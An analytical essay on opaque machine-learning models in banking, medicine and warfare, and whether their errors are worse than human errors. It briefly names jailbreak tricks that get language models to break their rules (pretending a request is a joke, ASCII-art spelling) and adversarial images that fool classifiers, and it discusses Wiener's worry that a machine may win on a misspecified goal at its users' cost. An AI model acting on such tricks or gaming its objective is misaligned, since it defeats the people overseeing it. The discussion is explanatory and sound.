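# Opaque large-data algorithms in economic, military and medical systems, and whether their errors are worse than human errors

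## What is hidden in these systems, and from whom

Banks, hospitals and armed forces now use models to help make many decisions. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, instead of on rules that a person wrote. Developers fit the parameters to examples, called training data. The largest models have up to trillions of parameters and are trained on more text, images or records than anyone could review. When a model gives a wrong answer, the person harmed often cannot find out why, and sometimes the people who built the model cannot either. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it reached its output. The worry that opacity makes machine errors worse than human ones predates current systems, and it is hard to judge without knowing what is hidden and from whom.

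Lenders use models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and trading firms use them to forecast prices and place orders. Doctors use them to read scans and predict disease from patients' records. Insurers use them to price policies and sort claims. Intelligence agencies use them to search large collections of images, video, audio and text, as the US National Security Agency described in its research journal (NSA 2019). Armed forces use them to pick out and rank possible targets.

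### One loan, decided twice

Suppose a bank has a written rule to refuse loans to anyone who earns less than €25,000 a year or has missed two payments in the past twelve months. A clerk can read the rule, an applicant can check it against her own case, and a court can ask whether it is lawful. If the bank turns away someone who would have repaid, anyone reading the rule can see which condition led to the refusal, and the bank can change it.

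Now suppose the bank uses a fitted model. Its developers collect past applicants' records, including data such as income, age and address, and whether each applicant repaid. They choose a form for the model, such as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the notation of *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the model is a function f with parameters θ, and a loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does on the training data. Training changes θ, usually in many small steps, to reduce the loss. For a new applicant with data x, the model computes f(x). If the result is 0.794, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses as an example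 of a relatively high risk, the bank refuses the loan.

A small network of this kind, with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output, has 15,301 parameters. Anyone with access can print them all, but the printout is pages of decimals, and no line in it corresponds to "income too low". The developers chose the form of the network, the training procedure and the data, but, as Zednik points out, they did not choose the values. Knowing each value would not help them much either, because the values interact in nonlinear ways that make it close to impossible to predict or correct the output from them. The bank accepts this because fitting can find subtle regularities that no employee would have thought to write down.

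The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A model with three weights, fitted to the same records, is interpretable because a person can follow its whole calculation. Programs that people wrote by hand can also become unreadable. The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives the example of climate models, which scientists build up over years from separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. They add patches that have no theoretical motivation and serve only to keep the combined model running. Nobody can then say exactly what procedure the finished program carries out.

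### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) makes an influential distinction between three causes of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret on purpose. The people who deal with it may lack the technical training to read it. Or the mathematics of machine learning, at the scale where it becomes useful, may not match the way people reason.

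Each cause of opacity affects different people. Secrecy keeps the model from applicants, rival lenders, journalists who want to test it, and regulators with no legal power to demand the file. It also keeps the model from the bank if the bank buys its scores from an outside firm. The developer can still see the model, and disclosure would end the secrecy. But disclosure doesn't help people who lack the training to understand what is disclosed. If a bank published its code and all 15,301 parameters, the applicant, the loan officer and most judges would still need an expert to interpret them. When the opacity comes from scale and mathematics, the expert and the developer can't interpret the model either.

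A European case shows the limits of disclosure. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to disclose. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the resulting judgment, says that handing over an algorithm is not enough and that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a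 commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reads the judgment to mean that even a detailed description of every stage of the decision would be insufficient.

The judges held that a firm claiming trade secrecy must give the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Whatever the customer receives must make sense to a lay reader. That is harder for a firm to provide when its own engineers cannot follow its model.

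What a person needs to know about a system depends on the job they have to do. Zednik takes six roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and applies them to a system for assessing loan risk.

| Role | In the bank's case | What this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | The format of each entry, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides | That 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
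| Decision-subject | The present applicant | Which factors contributed to the refusal |
| Data-subject | A past applicant | Which of their personal data the training data contain |
| Creator | Software engineer | Which parameters or internal representations turn the inputs into the score |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the model links a foreign birthplace to high risk |

Some philosophers argue that opacity hinders only developers in their work. Zednik replies that they overlook how many other people need to find things out about these systems. The bank teller is his weakest case, since a user manual would cure the teller's ignorance, which has little to do with machine learning. His strongest is the examiner, because a regulator who cannot tell whether birthplace affects the score cannot enforce a law against discrimination, however well the bank has documented its software.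 Zednik also observes that most of these people don't need to see inside the machine. The applicant and the examiner want to know about the world outside it, specifically which facts about people go together with which scores and whether that pattern is legitimate.

### What skilled people cannot see

Philosophers of science had terms for the developer's own ignorance before machine learning became common. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque to them if they could never know all those elements, given the kind of being they are. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. The bank's model may be opaque to the applicant and less so to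 an engineer, and an examiner may understand it better in June than in May. Humphreys thought most computational science was essentially opaque, because its calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

Creel objects that speed does not make a computation opaque. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Size can make checking by hand impractical. At one multiplication a second, a person could work through the small loan network in a little over four hours, while a model with a trillion parameters, at one multiplication for each, would take more than 31,000 years. Even after the four-hour check confirmed the figure of 0.794, the person still could not say why this applicant scored high or how much each unit contributed.

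Humphreys and Zednik differ on how permanent this opacity is. Humphreys's wording ties it to human nature. Zednik reads the impossibility of fully understanding these systems as practical, due to limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce the opacity but perhaps never eliminate it. Much of the later disagreement over machine errors depends on which of them is closer to the truth.

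The phrase "relevant elements" is also a problem because, as *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out, nobody can be sure in advance which knowledge will matter. The paper prefers a later definition by Durán and Formanek, under which a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. The change matters for the bank because a loan officer can justify a refusal without knowing every multiplication, as long as the officer has grounds that would stand up to a challenge. Similarly, an astronomer does not have to know every circuit in a telescope, though philosophers have long argued over how much the user of an instrument does need to know.

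Creel classifies the missing knowledge by what it is about. She sets aside secrecy and laypeople's ignorance, and considers only what skilled developers or users don't know.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. A fitted model involves two easily confused algorithms, the one used to fit the model and the one that fitting produces. The bank's developers can describe the fitting in detail but may be unable to state the resulting rule for scoring applicants.

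Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Experts can lack this knowledge even for software they use every day. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages, got different results, and traced the difference to coding errors. According to Creel, the field had been unaware of these errors.

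Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, on a particular machine and with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the program will not reveal this. Similarly, if a teller types a loan applicant's date of birth with the day first where the system expects the year first, the score will be meaningless even though the algorithm and code are sound. Here the developer may well know less than the bank, which holds the record of what the teller typed.

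A system can have any one of the three without the others. This counts against the hope, which Creel finds in Humphreys's earlier work, that breaking a program into small acceptable steps would make the whole understandable.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose the applicant with the score of 0.794 would in fact have repaid. A demand to "explain this error" can then mean at least four things. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation, which attribute the output f(x) to the inputs, the training examples or the internal parts of the model. An inquiry would add a fourth, which identifies the people and procedures that let the error through.

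The most common kind of post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output, is a feature attribution. It gives each input i a score φᵢ(x), its share of the credit for the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that most such scores measure association relative to a chosen set of reference cases. They measure what would happen if somebody changed the input only under assumptions that rarely hold. So even if date of birth has the largest score, a different date of birth might not have changed the output. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An applicant who plans to apply again needs this information, and a list of the biggest contributors does not generally supply it.

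A list of inputs also doesn't reveal the internal steps. Creel's example is LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near a single case. Applied to a diagnostic system, LIME can return a few symptoms that a doctor will recognise as reasons for diagnosing flu, although the system actually weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors and never used that formula. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal operations by which a network computes its output. Researchers assign a score γₖ(x) to each component k, which may be a single unit, a layer or a whole subnetwork. An engineer who wants to repair the bank's model needs this kind of answer, but it would be no use to the applicant.

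An output can also be attributed to training examples. Here the score ψⱼ(x) belongs to a past applicant j, and in its simplest version it measures how the output changes when developers remove that person's record and retrain the model. If the bank's data held few people of the applicant's age, and most of those few had defaulted in one bad year, the attribution to inputs would still identify "date of birth", just as it would if the teller had typed the date in the wrong order. The typing error can be fixed by correcting the form, but the data problem requires collecting better data and retraining the model. Creel reports a likely case of a training-data problem in image recognition. Google researchers had a network generate pictures of what it classed as dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the training data had never included a dumbbell without an arm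 holding it.

All three answers can be complete and still leave out the decisions people made. Somebody bought or built the model, chose the records, tested it on some kinds of applicant and perhaps not on others, decided that 0.794 was high enough for a refusal, and decided whether a loan officer could overrule it. If the bank had tested the model only on mortgages and then used it for small personal loans, no score for any input, component or training example would show this. The evidence would be in contracts, test reports and the recollections of staff. An inquiry could find it without opening the model, but a bank could fail to keep it even if the model were readable.

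## The view that these errors are worse than human errors

A model that misapplies a bank's rule on missed payments wrongs applicants at every branch, while a clerk who misreads the rule wrongs only the applicants that clerk handles. People who think machine errors are worse have reasons besides scale. Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, which applies the view to economic, social and military systems, argues that programs act without understanding the situation, and that the people who depend on them can see neither the code nor the motives behind it. The essay cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which a faulty program nearly bankrupted in 2012, but the argument is much older and began with programs that played checkers.

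### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine must stay under its maker's control because nothing comes out of it that the maker did not put in. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His counterexample was a program that learned checkers. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of quantities such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing to search its past games for the weights that best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. As with the bank's loan model, the programmer had not chosen the winning weights.

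Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that the machine might finish its task long before they understood it, so that their criticism would come too late to matter. Creel is right that people can check a fast computation afterwards, but a check made after a missile launch cannot undo the launch.

The argument rests on missing feedback as well as speed. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for the owner to follow, and he could stop it at any time, but he does not know that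 he should. A bank can be in the same position because it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Wiener's military example adds the problem of badly specified goals. He expected learning machines to help run a push-button war. Their trainers would have to use war games, because fighting enough real wars of that kind to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Opacity makes this worse, because operators who cannot understand the machine's tactics cannot spot the mismatch in time to intervene.

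Wiener's article draws its cases from a board game, some fables and two hypothetical machines, and describes no actual disaster. Its strongest warning applies only to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in. An army choosing targets comes closer to that condition than a bank that can reverse a refusal the following week.

### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that Wiener's prediction had come true. He published a shorter version of this argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum 1972) and the fullest version in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He wrote that teams of programmers build large systems over many years. By the time an institution starts using one, most of the original programmers have left,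 and no person or small group can understand the whole.

He argued that, as a result, institutions make decisions by criteria that nobody knows explicitly, and that they cannot change the system much because a large change to something nobody understands is likely to break it. Eurozine quotes a long passage from the 1976 chapter in which he concluded that such systems "can therefore only grow".

Weizenbaum contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a complicated program for applied mathematics that he did not object to. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks one of Mathlab's results is wrong is disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory and can argue against it. The target selection systems that the US military used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games had no such theory behind them. Weizenbaum called them patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until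 they worked. An officer who doubted the output had no theory to argue against, and in Weizenbaum's view nobody was any longer responsible for "what the machine says". When his father settled disputes by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree.

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) argued that the harder a computer system is to understand, the more its users have to take it on trust.

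On 11 September 1971, a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, the only accident for which Weizenbaum gave a figure. The accident supports the claim that a single mistake in a program can affect everything the program controls, but not the claim about incomprehensibility, since he did not say that anyone had trouble finding the error.

Weizenbaum's examples were all programs that people had written by hand. In 2013, in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier thought instead that a skilled reader could trace a decision through conventional code, however complex, but that predictions from very large data sets would end this. Their example is a program by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that ranked New York's manholes by fire risk for the electricity company Con Edison. It began with 106 predictors, and Rudin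 could tell the managers why a manhole ranked high. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier ask what she could have told them if the system had generated 601 predictors, most of them with tiny weights, that improved accuracy only in combination.

Weizenbaum would have rejected Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's account of conventional code. If he was right, a bank that replaced its fitted model with thousands of hand-written rules might not understand its decisions any better. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier were also more hopeful than Weizenbaum. They proposed a profession of independent auditors, called algorithmists, who would have access to the data and the programs. A person refused a mortgage or an operation could turn to them.

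### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the explanation still missing when people use an answer without knowing why it is right. His first examples come from medicine. In the leaflet for Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake, the way its active ingredient works is listed as unknown. Drug companies have long tested substances on animals such as mice, moved the promising ones into human trials and left the explanation for later. Aspirin dates from 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995. Some explanations are found quickly, some take a century and others are never found.

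He argues that machine learning spreads this way of working from drugs to almost any field with enough data, because a model supplies answers without a theory. He thinks it is sometimes acceptable to rely on unexplained answers. Only a pedant, he says, would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism, and he is content for a model to invent pizza recipes that nobody can explain. He worries about high-stakes uses, where he sees three dangers.

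One concern is failure in unusual cases. Knowing why a method works gives some idea of where it will stop working, which its record alone does not. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked unchanged, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle. Similar tricks work on programs that classify skin lesions, and Zittrain notes that someone might use them for money if a false finding led an insurer to pay. People designed all these inputs to cause errors, so the examples show that such errors are possible but not how often they would occur in routine hospital work. Zittrain also worries that a long run of correct answers will persuade institutions to do without the human judges who could check later answers.

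Intellectual debt also builds up between systems, as models produce data that other models take in. Zittrain contrasts this with technical debt, the complexity that builds up when a firm hastily patches its own software. When the Royal Bank of Scotland botched a routine update in 2012, millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. The bank knew it was responsible for finding the fault, but no firm is responsible for how many firms' models behave together. Zittrain compares the problem to drug interactions, where the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of drugs. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs, which a laboratory might manage to test, but more than a million combinations of two or more.

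Zittrain worries most that researchers may stop looking for theories. Companies own much of the useful data and may be satisfied with answers alone. If public funders come to prefer answers too, academics will have less reason to look for explanations, and they may never hear of the answers that companies keep to themselves. When a theory stops working, people can notice the problem and look for a better theory. Without a theory, it is hard to dismiss even the nearly perfect correlation between the divorce rate in Maine and how much margarine people eat. Zittrain is predicting how scientists will behave, and his evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as one protein researcher's complaint that his field gives more prestige to large data sets than to new ideas.

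Other writers use the medical comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. A Eurozine article points out that doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding them, and argues against holding software to a stricter standard. However, a new drug must pass trials before doctors can prescribe it, so the comparison supports opaque models only if they have been tested about as thoroughly.

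### Two booksellers

Zittrain uses the pricing of a book to illustrate the danger of interaction. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon had 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Gawker, *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*). Eisen watched the prices of the new copies climb and worked out the rules behind them. A seller called profnath always charged 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook, which charged about 1.27059 times profnath's price (Gizmodo, *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*). Eisen guessed that profnath owned the book and wanted to offer the lowest price. He thought bordeebook did not own it and charged enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

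If profnath charges p, bordeebook sets its price at 1.27059p, and profnath then sets its own at 0.9983 × 1.27059p, or about 1.26843p. Each round raises both prices by 26.8 per cent, so after n rounds a price is 1.26843ⁿ times its starting value, and it doubles about every three rounds. A new copy that began at $35.54 would pass a million dollars in the 44th round. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. Ten rounds starting from bordeebook's earlier price of $2,198,177.95 give a figure within a few hundred dollars of that peak.

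Neither rule was foolish in itself. The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1, and they would have fallen if bordeebook had added less than 0.17 per cent. Neither seller could have discovered this by studying only its own rule. But both rules were easy to understand, Eisen recovered them from the published prices, and Zittrain himself says that they surely involved no sophisticated machine learning. The example is therefore evidence about interaction between algorithms, not about opacity. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting models to be much harder to predict, and cites the "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010 as a sign of what could happen.

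### Safeguards built for people

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published on Schneier on Security, is about how people catch mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long grow careless. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Accountants enter every sum twice, and appeal courts review judges' decisions. Each practice relies on some knowledge of how people go wrong.

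Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and these mistakes cluster, so one error in calculus suggests others on related questions. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often know when they are out of their depth and admit it. According to the essay, large language models, which are trained on text and produce text, don't follow these patterns. Their mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects, and a model may be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, while sounding equally confident in both cases.

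The way errors are distributed can greatly affect how many a supervisor catches. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and has time to review 1,000. If 90 of the errors fall among the 1,000 hardest cases, a reviewer who reads those files can catch 90. If the errors are spread evenly, reviewing 1,000 files catches about 10. The error rate is one per cent in both cases, but about nine times as many mistakes get through in the second. This is why Schneier and Sanders say that the important difference is the weirdness of AI mistakes, not their frequency or severity.

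People who hold this view concede that many of these errors resemble human ones. A small change in the wording of a question can completely change a language model's answer, but opinion pollsters see the same thing in people. Models favour familiar names such as "America", much as people reach for whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, though training has already reduced that fault. Many of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people, but others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters.

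The essay proposes two lines of research. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, so that the old safeguards would work again. Or institutions could build new safeguards that machines tolerate and people do not, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. Either could work without anyone understanding how the model works internally, so this part of the case against machine errors does not depend on opacity. It rests on the claim about how the errors are distributed, which applied to the language models of January 2025. The essay gives no figures for that claim.

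### Errors without a known limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2025 that opacity keeps AI systems out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set limits on what the systems will do and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He said opacity is also a legal barrier to some uses, such as assessing mortgages, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He expected that understanding the inside of a model better would help developers put bounds on its possible errors.

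Zittrain's argument is about the worst error a system might make, which testing measures far less well than the average error. If a model makes no catastrophic mistakes in 10,000 test cases, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system making a million decisions a year could still make up to about 300 such mistakes annually. Even this bound holds only if the cases in use resemble the test cases, and Zittrain worries that unusual cases may not. Someone who could see how the model reaches its answers might be able to rule out some kinds of failure altogether.

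Amodei describes institutions as cautious, whereas Weizenbaum feared that they would use such systems anyway. Both can be right about different institutions. If a bank decides against using a model because it is opaque, the model's benefits are lost, and there are no machine errors to compare with human ones. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI models, so he has a commercial interest in removing the barriers he describes.

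### Six claims in one word

"Worse" stands for at least six separate claims in these arguments, and evidence for one may not support another. For example, the booksellers' prices rose out of control even though anyone could explain them, and a model can give baffling answers that a careful supervisor catches every time. Each claim also compares machines with people, so it fails if people do just as badly.

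- Nobody knows what the model learned from. Google Translate, in Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's example, drew on billions of pages of translations, which no one could read. A searchable record of the training data would weaken this claim.
- The mistakes are unfamiliar. This is Schneier and Sanders's claim, and it would be wrong if people and machines mostly failed on the same cases.
- The mistakes pile up. Independent errors partly cancel out over many decisions, but errors that many institutions share do not. The claim requires machines to share their errors more than people do.
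- Nobody can explain the mistakes, even afterwards. Weizenbaum thought this true of large hand-written programs as well as of learning machines. Engineers could refute it by tracing wrong outputs to their causes and showing that a repair removes them.
- Outsiders cannot find the mistakes. Edge makes secrecy central to the danger. The claim would be false if patients, loan applicants or independent researchers could detect serious errors without the owner's help.
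- Supervisors do not catch the mistakes. Wiener gave the reasons, too little time and too little information. What would count against him is a record of people who approve a machine's outputs and reliably reject the wrong ones.

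## The view that human judgement is just as opaque

People who hold this view accept that models are hard to understand, but argue that the people models replace are too, that everyone tolerates this, and that an institution should choose between a person and a model by comparing their results. A loan officer who refuses an applicant can usually give a reason, while the bank's fitted model cannot, but that difference matters less if the officer's stated reason is not the real one.

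The view applies only to decisions that call for judgement, not to those a clerk makes by applying a bank's written rule. It is fairer to compare algorithms with a loan officer deciding how far to trust an applicant with an irregular income, a judge setting bail or a radiologist reading a scan.

### A stricter standard for machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to rules that demand more of machines than of officials. One of their examples is from the British House of Lords committee on AI, which wrote in 2018 that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if that meant losing some accuracy. No judge or doctor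 could fully explain a decision if that meant describing what happened in their brain.

The argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain what a system does, which are by its physical make-up, by its design, or by beliefs and desires, as if it were a rational agent. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her wish to save explains the choice, and a list of her brain states would not help anyone understand it. Judges and officials justify their decisions in the same everyday terms. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs should be explained in these terms too. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night, and she could act on that without seeing the model's parameters.

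In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent. Much of the evidence for human opacity comes from psychology. Many philosophical critics accept that evidence but reject the second premise, because two systems can be equally opaque when only one of them is easy to improve.

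### Reasons that people give afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In the best-known case, researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explaining their choices often pick a plausible-sounding cause instead of observing the real one.

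Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of the studies behind their claim found clear evidence that the subjects did have access to those processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could be right that the last pair felt softest without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

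The next experiment is harder to explain away, because participants justified choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials they secretly switched the pictures, handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants often failed to notice even conspicuous switches, and their explanations did not differ from those for real choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues connected the effect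 to Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they said was much cited but had no experimental programme to continue it.

The experiments with stockings and photographs involved trivial choices, and people may know their reasons better when they have deliberated and kept notes. Evidence from courts suggests that judges still misdescribe how they decide. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider charges, criminal history, employment and local ties when they set bail, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. US federal courts say they apply tests with up to thirteen factors when they decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but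 they appear to use only two, the similarity of the marks and how closely related the products are.

These findings cast doubt on the judges' explanations, but they also show that an outsider can work out a person's rule from the record of decisions. Those rules were short, and a large neural network may not have a rule that can be stated so briefly.

People cannot explain some of their judgements. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, writes a "2" on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a 2. He says that whatever features people list, he can produce another handwritten 2 that has none of them. He thinks radiologists also read scans without knowing exactly how they do it.

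### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand explanations the way engineering does. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors seldom have such complete knowledge. They have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and how it works remains uncertain. Zittrain thinks somebody ought to fill such gaps in understanding, whereas London thinks it is reasonable to put knowing that a treatment works ahead of knowing why.

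His best evidence is a set of cases where a good explanation misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because a theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Another plausible theory led doctors to give women with late-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which harmed patients and used up scarce resources. Researchers who expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent lung cancer had to stop their trial early, because the people who took them had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there, although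 their developers usually have some explanation of why they should work.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "simply a lethal prejudice". But he wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks for which its accuracy has been measured. He also wants hospitals to compare each model with standard care in prospective trials, and to keep checking it as conditions change.

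The best-known case against London's view is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The researchers gave up some accuracy for a more readable model in which they could correct the weight on asthma. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care and wrong only as a guide to who needs that care. The remedy, he says, is to be clear about what question a data set can answer. That is true, but a test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, so somebody had to notice the link with asthma to know that the question was the wrong one.

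On 20 February 2020, Hinton asked his Twitter followers to imagine a cancer patient choosing between an inexplicable AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The researcher Kate Crawford replied that it matters who the 10 per cent not cured by the AI surgeon are. If the developers had trained it mostly on white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients.

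*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* considers the implications of her reply. If the machine fails only on patients whom the human surgeon would also have failed, everyone should choose the machine. But suppose that, out of 100 patients, the machine fails on 10 with unusual tumours, the surgeon fails on 20 with small ones, and only two patients are in both groups. A hospital that chose correctly between machine and surgeon for each patient would cure 98. The human cure rate is also an average across many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90 per cent. A hospital could learn all of this by sorting outcomes by type of patient, so the objection is a stronger argument for better records than for explanation.

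### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hinton's example assumes that someone knows both cure rates. Real comparisons between people and models face the selective-labels problem: the human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have fled or committed a crime. Similarly, a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid their loans.

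A researcher might assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and with the same criminal record. But the judge may have jailed someone because of a fact missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. The jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than released ones who look identical on file, and the model would seem better than it is. Judges may also pursue aims other than prediction, such as retribution, so a long sentence does not necessarily mean that the judge misjudged the risk.

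Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) chose bail decisions partly to limit this last difficulty, since the judges in their data were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. They also used the courts' random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike on average. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, use the model to pick the ten riskiest to jail, and count the offences among the other 80. The lenient judge released all 80, so their outcomes are on record and the count can be compared with that for the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers simulated results under a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen.

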